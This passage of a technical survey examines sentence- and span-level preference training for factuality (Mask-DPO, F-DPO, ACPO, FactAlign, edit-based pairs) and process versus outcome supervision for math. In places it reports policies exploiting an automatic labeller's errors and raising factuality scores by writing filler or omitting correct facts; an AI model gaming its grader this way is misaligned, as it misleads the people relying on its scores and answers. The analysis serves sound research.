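Plain DPO sums over every sentence, giving totals of +3 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40. The mask removes the last sentence of the preferred answer and the first and last sentences of the rejected one. The totals become +2 and −2, and the loss rises to −log σ(0.4), or about 0.51, because it no longer counts the policy's changes in making "steel" more likely and "wrought iron" less likely.

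The mask changes the gradient in the same way. In plain DPO, the gradient with respect to each sentence's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.033. With the mask, it is 0.040 for the five remaining sentences and zero for the three masked ones. The two answers don't share any opening text, as Step-DPO's mathematics pairs do, so labels are needed to identify the sentences that matter.

The mask leaves some of the labels' information unused. The labeller marked "Its frame is steel" as false, but the loss doesn't make that sentence less likely or "Its frame is wrought iron" more likely. Both sentences also remain in the context for the text that follows them, so the policy may practise writing true sentences after a false one.

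### Results on unseen topics

The test set has 177 questions on topics that aren't in the training set. ANAH-v2 counted true and false sentences across all the answers. The team also used FactScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into single facts and checks whether Wikipedia supports each.

| Model | True sentences | False sentences | Share true (ANAH-v2) | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
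| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| with plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| with Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.53% | 25.56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 520 | 453 | 53.44% | 21.92% |

Plain DPO achieved about two thirds of the gain on both measures, with 19 of the 28 points on the labeller's measure and 4.0 of the 6.1 points on FactScore. But the pairs for plain DPO were themselves chosen by counting sentence labels, so the experiment measures what the labels add when they are also used in the loss. It doesn't include a run on pairs that someone chose by judging whole answers.

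How the pairs were chosen had a large separate effect. Gu and colleagues also trained the same model with the method of Tian and colleagues, which uses plain DPO too but chooses pairs by FactScore. This model scored 56.83% on the labeller's measure, nearly 12 points below plain DPO on pairs chosen with ANAH-v2. It also scored lower on FactScore, at 22.67%, even though its training pairs were chosen by FactScore.

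The mask might help only because it changes how strongly different parts of the answers affect training, which could also explain other gains over plain DPO. Three DPO variants trained on the same pairs without sentence labels provide some evidence against this. TDPO, which controls drift from the reference model token by token, scored 70.95%. DPOP, which penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability, scored 67.08%. SePO, which trains only on tokens selected by another model, scored 58.45%. A stricter control would mask the same number of sentences at random, but the paper doesn't include one.

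As a side effect, Mask-DPO lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.7% to 47.7%, which is more than the "slight decrease" that Gu and colleagues describe. Accuracy on the science questions of GPQA rose from 26.8% to 31.8%, and changes on three other tests of mathematics and coding were smaller.

### The labeller as judge

Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 to choose the training pairs, set the mask and grade the final answers. Using its labels to pick the best of 32 answers favours true sentences but also false ones it mislabels as true, and the mask then keeps both kinds in the loss. The policy can therefore exploit the labeller's errors, as with the automatic scores on QA-Feedback. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added FactScore because of it.

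By FactScore, the mask's advantage over plain DPO is 2.1 points instead of 9.1. The average fact counts suggest an even smaller advantage, of one point. Plain DPO's answers averaged 5.71 supported facts and 18.98 unsupported ones, and the masked version's averaged 5.90 and 18.59. The pooled shares of supported facts are therefore 23.1% and 24.1%.

FactScore is not an ideal check either, since its developers designed it for biographies and the test questions also cover places, events and objects. Gu and colleagues tested Mask-DPO on biographies, which suit FactScore better, but did not report a biography score for plain DPO trained on the same pairs. The 9-point advantage therefore depends on the labeller's own judgement, and the independent evidence supports a much smaller advantage.

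### Accuracy gained by saying less

Mask-DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's FactScore from 30.29% to 39.39% on 183 requests for biographies, a kind of task absent from the training data. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 40.47%. Such a large gain outside the training domain is unusual. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues) compared several preference-learning methods for factuality and found minimal gains at best in new domains.

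The counts show how the score rose:

| Model | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| with the method of Tian and colleagues | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| with Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

After Mask-DPO, biographies contained 43% fewer facts. The model dropped 52% of the incorrect facts and 28% of the correct ones, or about 3.5 incorrect facts for each correct one. Many readers would accept that trade, but those who want to learn about the person get about half as many correct facts as they would from the 70-billion-parameter model, which has nearly the same score.

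On the main test, the masked model wrote more true sentences than the original, 548 against 461, but FactScore found no increase in supported facts, with 5.90 per answer after training and 5.95 before. One possible reason is that sentences without any fact count as true. In the example that Gu and colleagues print, the trained model's explanation of the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, includes the sentences "Here are some key facts about hei-tiki" and "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!", while the original model's answer has no such filler. The number of sentences also varies a lot between similar training runs. When the team sampled the training answers at a temperature of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the trained model wrote 733 true sentences instead of 548 and scored 1.5 points lower.

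In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods. In the extreme case, a reinforcement-learning method called FAITH produced the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the original model, but its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, against 12.0 for the original.

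A common remedy is F1@K, which combines the share of supported claims with recall, where an answer gets full recall only if it has at least K supported claims. Another is to change the reward, as in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), where each correct claim adds 1 and every claim, correct or not, subtracts a small amount ε. Applied to the biography counts above, this reward would favour the Mask-DPO answers only if ε were above 0.22. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) addresses filler in answers based on retrieved passages by giving no reward to a sentence if a checking model would accept it from the question alone, or if the policy copied it from the passages.

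### Which questions, and whose answers

With a fixed number of training questions, spreading them over more topics worked better than asking more about each topic:

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
| 8,046 | 77.53% | 77.53% |

A test run contains about 700 sentences, so each score has a standard error of at least 1.6 points from chance alone. The 4-point gap in the first row is suggestive, but the 1.5-point gap in the second could be due to chance. In either direction, each additional third of the data still raised the score by four to six points.

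Gu and colleagues suggest that a model confuses facts about topics that it represents similarly, and that correcting it on one topic also helps on similar topics. To test this, they split the training topics into a half nearer to the test topics and a half farther away, as measured by the model's own internal representations. Training on the nearer half gave 73.43%, and training on the farther half gave 68.94%. When they measured distance with other models' representations, the gap was under one point, about the same as between two random halves.

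The source of the answers mattered more than the number of questions. When the 32 answers came from InternLM2-7B, another model of similar size, the score was 59.43%, 18 points lower than with the policy's own answers. A third version let the policy read the reference document while writing candidates for the preferred answer, but not for the rejected one. The trained model scored 39.43%, below its starting point, even though the preferred answers should have been more accurate. It wrote more than twice as many sentences as before training, and 61% of them were false. A plausible explanation is that it learned to include as much detail as it would with the document, which it did not have at test time.

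These results also mean that sentence labels from one model's answers may be much less useful for training another model, so each new policy needs new samples and new labels. Collecting these is practical with an automatic labeller but very expensive with human labellers.

### Two methods that keep whole-answer pairs

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose F-DPO, which adds a single label to each answer, "factual" or "hallucinated". If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then trains with

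$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)\big]$$

where Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The recommended λ is 100. With β = 0.1, this subtracts 10 inside the logistic function, so a pair with Δh = 1 starts with about twice the usual push and keeps nearly all of it until the two log-ratios are almost 100 apart. In effect, training never eases off on those pairs.

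The label is too coarse for long answers. Both answers about the Eiffel Tower contain a false sentence, so both would be labeled hallucinated, and F-DPO would reduce to plain DPO for this pair. Even if 90% of sentences were true and errors were independent, 41% of five-sentence answers would contain an error. Chaduvula and colleagues list partly correct answers as a limitation of the method. They also generated hallucinated versions of factual answers, which gave them more clearly contrasting pairs.

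They trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and scored the results. For Llama-3-8B, the share of answers with a low factuality score was 25.8% before training, 29.0% after plain DPO and 15.4% after F-DPO. Swapping alone gave 26.0% and the λ term alone 23.4%, so most of the gain needed both. Gemma-2-2B got worse, from 9.8% to 11.6%. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions, the Llama model's share barely changed, from 2.0% to 2.1%. The factuality score also measures things other than facts. In one example, the judge gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that declined.

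*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACPO, a method that scores single sentences but trains on whole answers. It samples 30 answers to a question, splits them into sentences and groups sentences with similar meanings. A sentence scores +1 if its group has at least two members and −1 if it stands alone. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become a pair for ordinary DPO. ACPO doesn't check the sentences against a source, so a mistake that the model makes repeatedly counts as correct. Scoring is much faster than checking the same sentences with GPT-4, taking 3.3 seconds per question instead of 922.

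Chen and colleagues also tested whether brevity alone makes a model more accurate. They trained Phi-3-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, to prefer the shortest of its sampled answers. Its biographies shrank to 11 claims, but 42.8% of these were correct, about the same as before training. With ACPO, 51.8% were correct. Leaving out claims therefore raises accuracy only if the training data indicate which ones to leave out.

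### Head-to-head comparisons

Neither Chaduvula and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared their method with Mask-DPO. The nearest comparison involves *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which also uses sentence labels in its loss. *FactAlign* starts from KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each output instead of a pair. It applies KTO to whole answers and also to each sentence given the text before it. A sentence is "good" only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. Unlike Mask-DPO, this loss lowers the probability of false sentences in good answers and raises the probability of true sentences in bad ones.

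After one round of training on Gemma-2B, the version with the sentence term had a higher F1@100 than the version without it (77.1 against 73.1) and a higher share of correct claims (78.4% against 73.3%). This is a second controlled result in favour of using sentence labels in the loss, although Huang and Chen found that the sentence term sometimes made training unstable.

ACPO nevertheless beat FactAlign on the share of correct claims in three of four comparisons:

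| Model and test | Before training | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general topics | 79.8% of 121 claims | 83.3% of 120 | 82.1% of 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% of 61 | 57.1% of 57 | 58.0% of 68 |
| Phi-3-mini, general topics | 78.0% of 90 | 81.2% of 114 | 84.6% of 71 |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% of 88 | 47.1% of 101 | 51.8% of 67 |

The two largest margins, both for Phi-3-mini, came with far fewer claims. Multiplying the figures gives about 60 correct claims per answer on general topics for ACPO and 92 for FactAlign. With Llama-3-8B, ACPO produced more correct claims than FactAlign on both tests, so whole-answer training did well there. The two methods also differ in their losses and in how they judge sentences, so we can't tell from these results which unit of training is better.

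Amatya and colleagues included FactAlign and FLAME in a common benchmark. FLAME ranks whole answers by their share of supported claims and trains with DPO. In biographies, 35.1% of claims were supported before training, 33.8% after FLAME and 34.3% after FactAlign. On general questions, the share was 61.8% before training, 62.1% after FLAME and 59.8% after FactAlign. None of these changes was statistically significant. They ran each method only once. They also trained small add-on weights instead of the full model and used smaller training budgets than the original papers, so undertraining may explain part of the lack of improvement. When they tested FactAlign's released model, however, it scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it was trained from.

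They also found that scores depended more on the source of evidence than on the training method. When they checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long biographies, and the ranking of the methods changed.

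## Highlighted spans turned into edited answers

In Mask-DPO, a "false" label determines whether training ignores a sentence or makes it less likely, but it doesn't supply a better sentence. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they disliked in an answer, and the model that had written the answer used those highlights to revise it. The annotators also ranked whole answers, so the two kinds of data can be compared.

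### The answers and the highlights

The questions are more open-ended than those in QA-Feedback. GPT-4.1 wrote them from Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers on AI. One question asks for a staff training programme inspired by a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the source document in its prompt, wrote two answers to each question.

Three annotators first explained their likes and dislikes in their own words, which gave the team a list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as factual errors, wordiness and a lack of depth. Four new annotators then read pairs of answers, highlighted passages, ticked reasons for each highlight and chose the better answer. They marked 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones in 277 answers. The highlights average about 80 words, so many are closer in length to a paragraph than to a sentence.

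### One chain of edits

Llama, rather than the annotators, wrote the replacement text. CH-Wang and colleagues gave it the answer, the source document and one annotator's highlights and reasons. They prompted it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and to write out the whole answer again at each step. Llama could also adjust nearby text to keep the answer coherent. If a single step changed several places, the team discarded that chain of edits and generated a new one.

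One question was about a disappointed customer's review of a restaurant called Nacho Daddy and the expectations behind it. The published excerpt of the answer changed in four places. If each change fixed one highlighted span, the chain was:

| Version | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|
| 0 | Original answer |
| 1 | Deletes a sentence announcing that closer analysis reveals the reviewer's expectations |
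| 2 | Replaces a sentence about generous toppings with two longer ones about why every chip should be well covered |
| 4 | Rewords the line that introduces a comparison with dining trends |

The team built three kinds of training pair from such chains. In a first-edit pair, version 1 is preferred to version 0. In stepwise pairs, each version is preferred to the one just before it, so this chain gives four pairs. In a full-rewrite pair, version 4 is preferred to version 0.

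Nobody checked that each version was better than the one before. The last edit above barely changes the meaning, and CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its style or aims are inconsistent. Unlike ranked pairs, which record a person's judgement, stepwise pairs assume that the edit improved the answer.

### Time and agreement

Highlighting and ranking a pair of answers took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for ranking alone. Annotators made about ten highlights and ticked about 40 reasons in the extra 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that ranking already requires careful reading and thinking about reasons, so highlighting mostly records work that annotators would do anyway. Similarly, marking errors in QA-Feedback took no longer than ranking. Each annotated pair of answers yields about ten training pairs instead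 of one, although CH-Wang and colleagues caution that an edited pair may be worth less than a ranked one.

All four annotators labelled the same 100 items so that the team could measure agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which is agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.47 for rankings. If annotators chose the first and second answers equally often, this means that two annotators agreed on just under three quarters of items. Agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

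CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to annotators noticing different things. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, and an annotator who left a passage unmarked might still agree with another's complaint about it. If so, combining several annotators' highlights would show more of what readers want. But the labels could instead be noisy. The same annotator might mark different passages on another day, or object to things that hardly any other readers mind. Asking annotators to judge each other's highlights would help to decide between these explanations, but the team did not do this.

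The low agreement on exact spans is weak evidence for either reading, because two people who dislike the same paragraph will rarely start and end an 80-word highlight at the same words. Agreement might be higher on whole sentences, as it was in QA-Feedback, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not report sentence-level agreement.

Good results from training on the edits wouldn't show that the highlights helped either, because Llama might improve its answers just as much with randomly placed highlights or none. The experiment included neither control. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that revisions made with user feedback were consistently better than those made without it, by 6.2 points in a comparison involving GPT-OSS. This supports the value of human feedback for revision, but the paper doesn't test highlighted spans.

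### Where the improvement came from

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each kind of pair. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new questions, and GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions. The team converted the results to Elo scores, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of comparisons.

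| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for difference from best | Elo, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on full rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
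| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | (best) | 1629 |

With human judges, training on stepwise edits beat training on ranked pairs by 169 points, but training on full rewrites already gave 147 of those points. A full-rewrite pair is an answer-level pair. In these pairs, the highlights affected training only by helping Llama write the better answer, and CH-Wang and colleagues note that Llama could have written that answer in a single step. Most of the gain therefore came from using span feedback to write better answers. Training on stepwise pairs added only 22 points, which is well within the margin of error.

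In a footnote, CH-Wang and colleagues say that 9% more annotation time produced the rise from 1612 to 1634. But both models needed the highlights, so the extra time actually produced the rise from 1465.

The sample of stepwise pairs helps separate the effect of edit size from that of variety. It has as many pairs as the full-rewrite set, but the answers in each pair differ less. It scored 8 points higher with human judges and 15 lower with GPT-4, so smaller edits had no detectable advantage. First edits also change one span at a time, but they always correct the earliest disliked span, and they scored 95 points lower than the sample with human judges and 167 lower with GPT-4. Covering a variety of faults seems to matter more than keeping each edit small.

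The comparison with ranked pairs has a confound. All the models trained on edits first had supervised fine-tuning on the full rewrites. The ranked-pair model skipped this because ranking produces no rewrites. It also used DPO, while the others used a variant, APO-down, because these losses did best on validation data. Fine-tuning alone barely changed the score, at 1377 against 1383, so it probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, but it may have made the later preference training more effective. Starting the ranked-pair training from the same fine-tuned model would have tested this.

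### Fewer irrelevant differences

There is still a good argument for pairs that differ only slightly. Two separately written answers may differ in length, order, tone and many facts, and only some of these differences explain why one is better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that training will use any difference that lowers the loss, relevant or not. They therefore had GPT-4-turbo revise a model's answers while keeping most of the text, and used each revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. *DCRM* (2025) turns the same idea into a score for a pair that is high when the answers differ a lot in quality but little in wording or in probability under the reference model.

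Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of edit size in *TD-DPO*. They trained models to talk with autistic children without going along with the children's mistakes. GPT-4.1 rewrote replies to make the training pairs, with or without an instruction to change as little as possible. All five training methods they tried did better with the instruction, by 1.1 to 4.4 percentage points, or two to eight more acceptable replies on a test of 182 dialogues.

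### Why DPO can fail on near-identical answers

CH-Wang and colleagues found that training with plain DPO on stepwise pairs could make the model degenerate completely. The text after the edit is probably the cause. Text before the edit cancels out of the DPO loss, but text after it doesn't, because it follows a different beginning in each answer. Suppose the preferred answer says Fleming made his discovery "in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital" and the rejected one says "in 1941 at St Mary's Hospital". DPO makes the hospital's name more likely after 1928 and less likely after 1941. The model's internal representations of the two contexts are very similar, so each update partly undoes the other.

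Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived when this makes the preferred answer less likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. After one small DPO update, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

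where $C$ is a positive number. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.2 and point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95, their product is 1.14. The preferred answer's log-probability then falls by 0.14C and the rejected answer's by 0.30C. The gap between them widens, so the loss still improves.

Yuan and colleagues analyze a simplified model trained on a pair of answers that differ in one token. They show that training raises the probability of the edited token in the preferred answer, lowers the probability of the tokens after it, and leaves the probability of the tokens before it unchanged. They checked this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. The correct answer became more likely when the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both answers continued with the word "sentiment", and its probability fell further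 with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement".

The lost probability can move to the opposite of the preferred answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using data in which both answers were often refusals, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

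Razin and colleagues recommend training on clearly distinct answers, which seems to contradict the case for small edits. But on subsets of UltraFeedback, the number of edits separating two answers didn't predict the fall in the preferred answer's probability, while the similarity of the model's internal representations did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also notes that papers blaming similar answers for the problem have measured similarity in different ways. Short edits may therefore be safe in some datasets and harmful in others.

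### Losses designed for such pairs

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues changed the loss as well as the data. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) controls whether each answer becomes more or less likely, instead of controlling only the difference between them. It has two main versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

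APO-zero pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, and each push weakens as that answer's probability moves away from its starting value. With β = 0.1, once the rejected answer's log-ratio has fallen to −30, the downward push is less than a fifth of its original strength. A preferred answer whose probability hasn't changed still gets the full upward push. In DPO, both pushes weaken together. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more. It is meant for a policy whose answers are already better than the preferred ones in the data.

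The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the largest gain at any of 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
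| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| Better of two Llama answers | The other Llama answer | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both of the first two rows, so the large difference between them is good evidence that revising an answer works better than writing a new one. The advantage over ordinary pairs of Llama answers is less certain, because it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6 on a later version of the test. The revisions also shared only slightly more tokens with the originals (43%) than two Llama answers shared with each other (39%).

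APO-down did worst on these revisions but best on CH-Wang and colleagues' validation data. One possible reason is that their rewrites came from the same 8-billion-parameter model they were training, and they had already fine-tuned it on those rewrites. Making the rewrites even more likely may have brought little further improvement.

Another remedy is to give the shared text less weight. In the dialogues with autistic children, plain DPO lengthened replies from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and raised the repetition rate from 1.0% to 4.1%. Lai and colleagues then doubled the weight of the rejected reply's distinctive tokens and halved the weight of those it shared with the preferred reply. Replies averaged 7.8 tokens, the repetition rate fell to 0.3%, and the share that avoided going along with the child rose from 86.8% to 92.3%. Reducing the weight of shared tokens almost to zero gave worse results.

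### The quality of the preferred answer

Full rewrites have better preferred answers than first edits, and a wider quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors by using a reward model to sort answers by quality. Better preferred answers raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were held fixed.

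Their analysis suggests why. If preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this is exactly the distribution of preferred answers. But at the common setting of β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so training can push the policy well past that distribution.

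In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81, while supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers lowered it to 4.4.

The same happened with answer quality at a practical scale. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with data from much stronger models. Improving the preferred answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and made little difference after that. Pan and colleagues' lower-quality answers may have fallen below that level, which would reconcile the two results.

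CH-Wang and colleagues generated their rewrites with the model they were training, so the rewrites should be near that model's level. Fine-tuning on the rewrites alone had little effect, producing an Elo score of 1377. Then training the model to prefer the same rewrites to the original answers raised the score to 1612.

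## Human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions

In question answering, a person or model has to check each answer before it can be used for training. In mathematics, a program can often do this by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Labels on whole solutions are then free, so paying for labels on separate steps is worthwhile only if they work better. Outcome supervision means training on final answers, and process supervision means training on the steps.

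Two teams compared process supervision, which uses labels on each step, with outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer, about six months apart. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found similar final-answer accuracy with both in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. The teams used the labels in different ways and on problems of different difficulty, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

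### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. In one problem, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels, and the shore turns out to be 80 feet away. A model calculated 0.2 × 80 as 1.6, wrote that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gave 16 as its final answer. Since 16 is correct, a program that checks only final answers would accept this solution.

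For the step labels, annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a solution from the model. They marked the first step that contained a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was either wrong information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The team then labelled every step before the mark as correct and every step from the mark onwards as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution, but each annotator made only one judgement per solution. For a six-step solution, that judgement provides at most 2.8 bits of information, compared with up to six bits from six independent labels.

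Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four of them because they disagreed too often with the others. The rest agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of solutions. At first the team also asked annotators to correct the wrong step, but stopped because the task was hard to specify. Some annotators, for example, changed a valid alternative approach to bring it closer to the reference solution.

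The outcome reward model was trained on far more data, with 96 sampled solutions to each of 7,118 training problems. Each step's label recorded whether the solution's final answer was right. Because the process reward model had only 1,560 labelled solutions, the team started it from the trained outcome reward model and continued training at a much lower learning rate. The experiment therefore compares an outcome reward model with the same model after some additional training on human step labels.

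The team first trained some policies to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, and started others from a model with only five worked examples in its prompt. For reinforcement learning, the team sampled many solutions or steps, kept those with correct final answers or high reward-model scores, fine-tuned the policy on them and repeated the process. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions, and the team used a reward model to help choose one.

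| Training of the policy | Reward model used to choose | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Process | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome | 3.7% | 14.2% |
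| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process reward model | Process | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues base their finding of similar final-answer error on the 16.6% and 14.8% in the table. But both policies used the outcome reward model, and the process supervision in that comparison consisted of human-written solutions to imitate. The effect of the step labels is clearest in the two rows with imitation alone. Switching from the outcome reward model to the process reward model lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%, or nine of 1,319 test problems. It lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two of the 200 solutions people checked for each model. Either change could easily be due to chance.

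The team also compares a trace error of 12.4%, for its best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, with 3.8% for the process-based one. The 12.4% model had not first been trained to imitate human solutions. After such training, the same reinforcement learning gave 3.7%, so most of the difference comes from the human-written solutions.

Trace error was also hard to measure. The 12.4% is an average over two raters. Both found an error in 2.1% of solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%. In one of the five printed examples of trace errors, a rater rejected the solution because it had a blank step before the final answer.

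### How an outcome reward model came to check steps

Uesato and colleagues tested the outcome reward model on 162 other solutions. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and labels based on the final answer 77% of the time, even though it had been trained on final-answer labels.

Part of the explanation is that a reward model can't predict a mistake from the steps before it. Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step five. Its final answer is wrong, so outcome supervision labels all six steps "incorrect", while human labelers mark the first four "correct" and the last two "incorrect". The first four steps show no sign of the mistake, so if most solutions that begin this way reach the right answer, the model's best prediction for each of those steps is "correct". If it then detects the mistake at step five, its predictions match all six human labels but only two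 of the outcome labels.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared at the last step, where no foresight is needed. At that step, the two labels differ only when wrong reasoning has led to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

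The finding helps explain why, in the table, reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model's scores gave a lower trace error (5.5%) than reinforcement learning on final answers (12.4%). The scores already depended partly on whether the reasoning was correct. The finding also suggests why the human step labels added so little, since the process reward model started from a model that had already learned much of the information in those labels.

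Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger effect in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their verifier writes out its checks, labels each step and then judges whether the solution is right, but training rewards only the final judgement. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2.

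The written checks were essential, since training a related model added 13.9 points when it wrote them out and 0.7 when it gave only labels. The method failed with one weaker model, whose step labels got worse after an early peak even as its judgements of whole solutions kept improving. Gains were smaller on the actions of tool-using agents, where accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

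### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used the harder competition problems of MATH and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. They trained one model, the generator, to write each step of a solution on its own line. Human labellers then marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for example subtly misleading, or technically valid but unhelpful). The neutral label let the team decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong.

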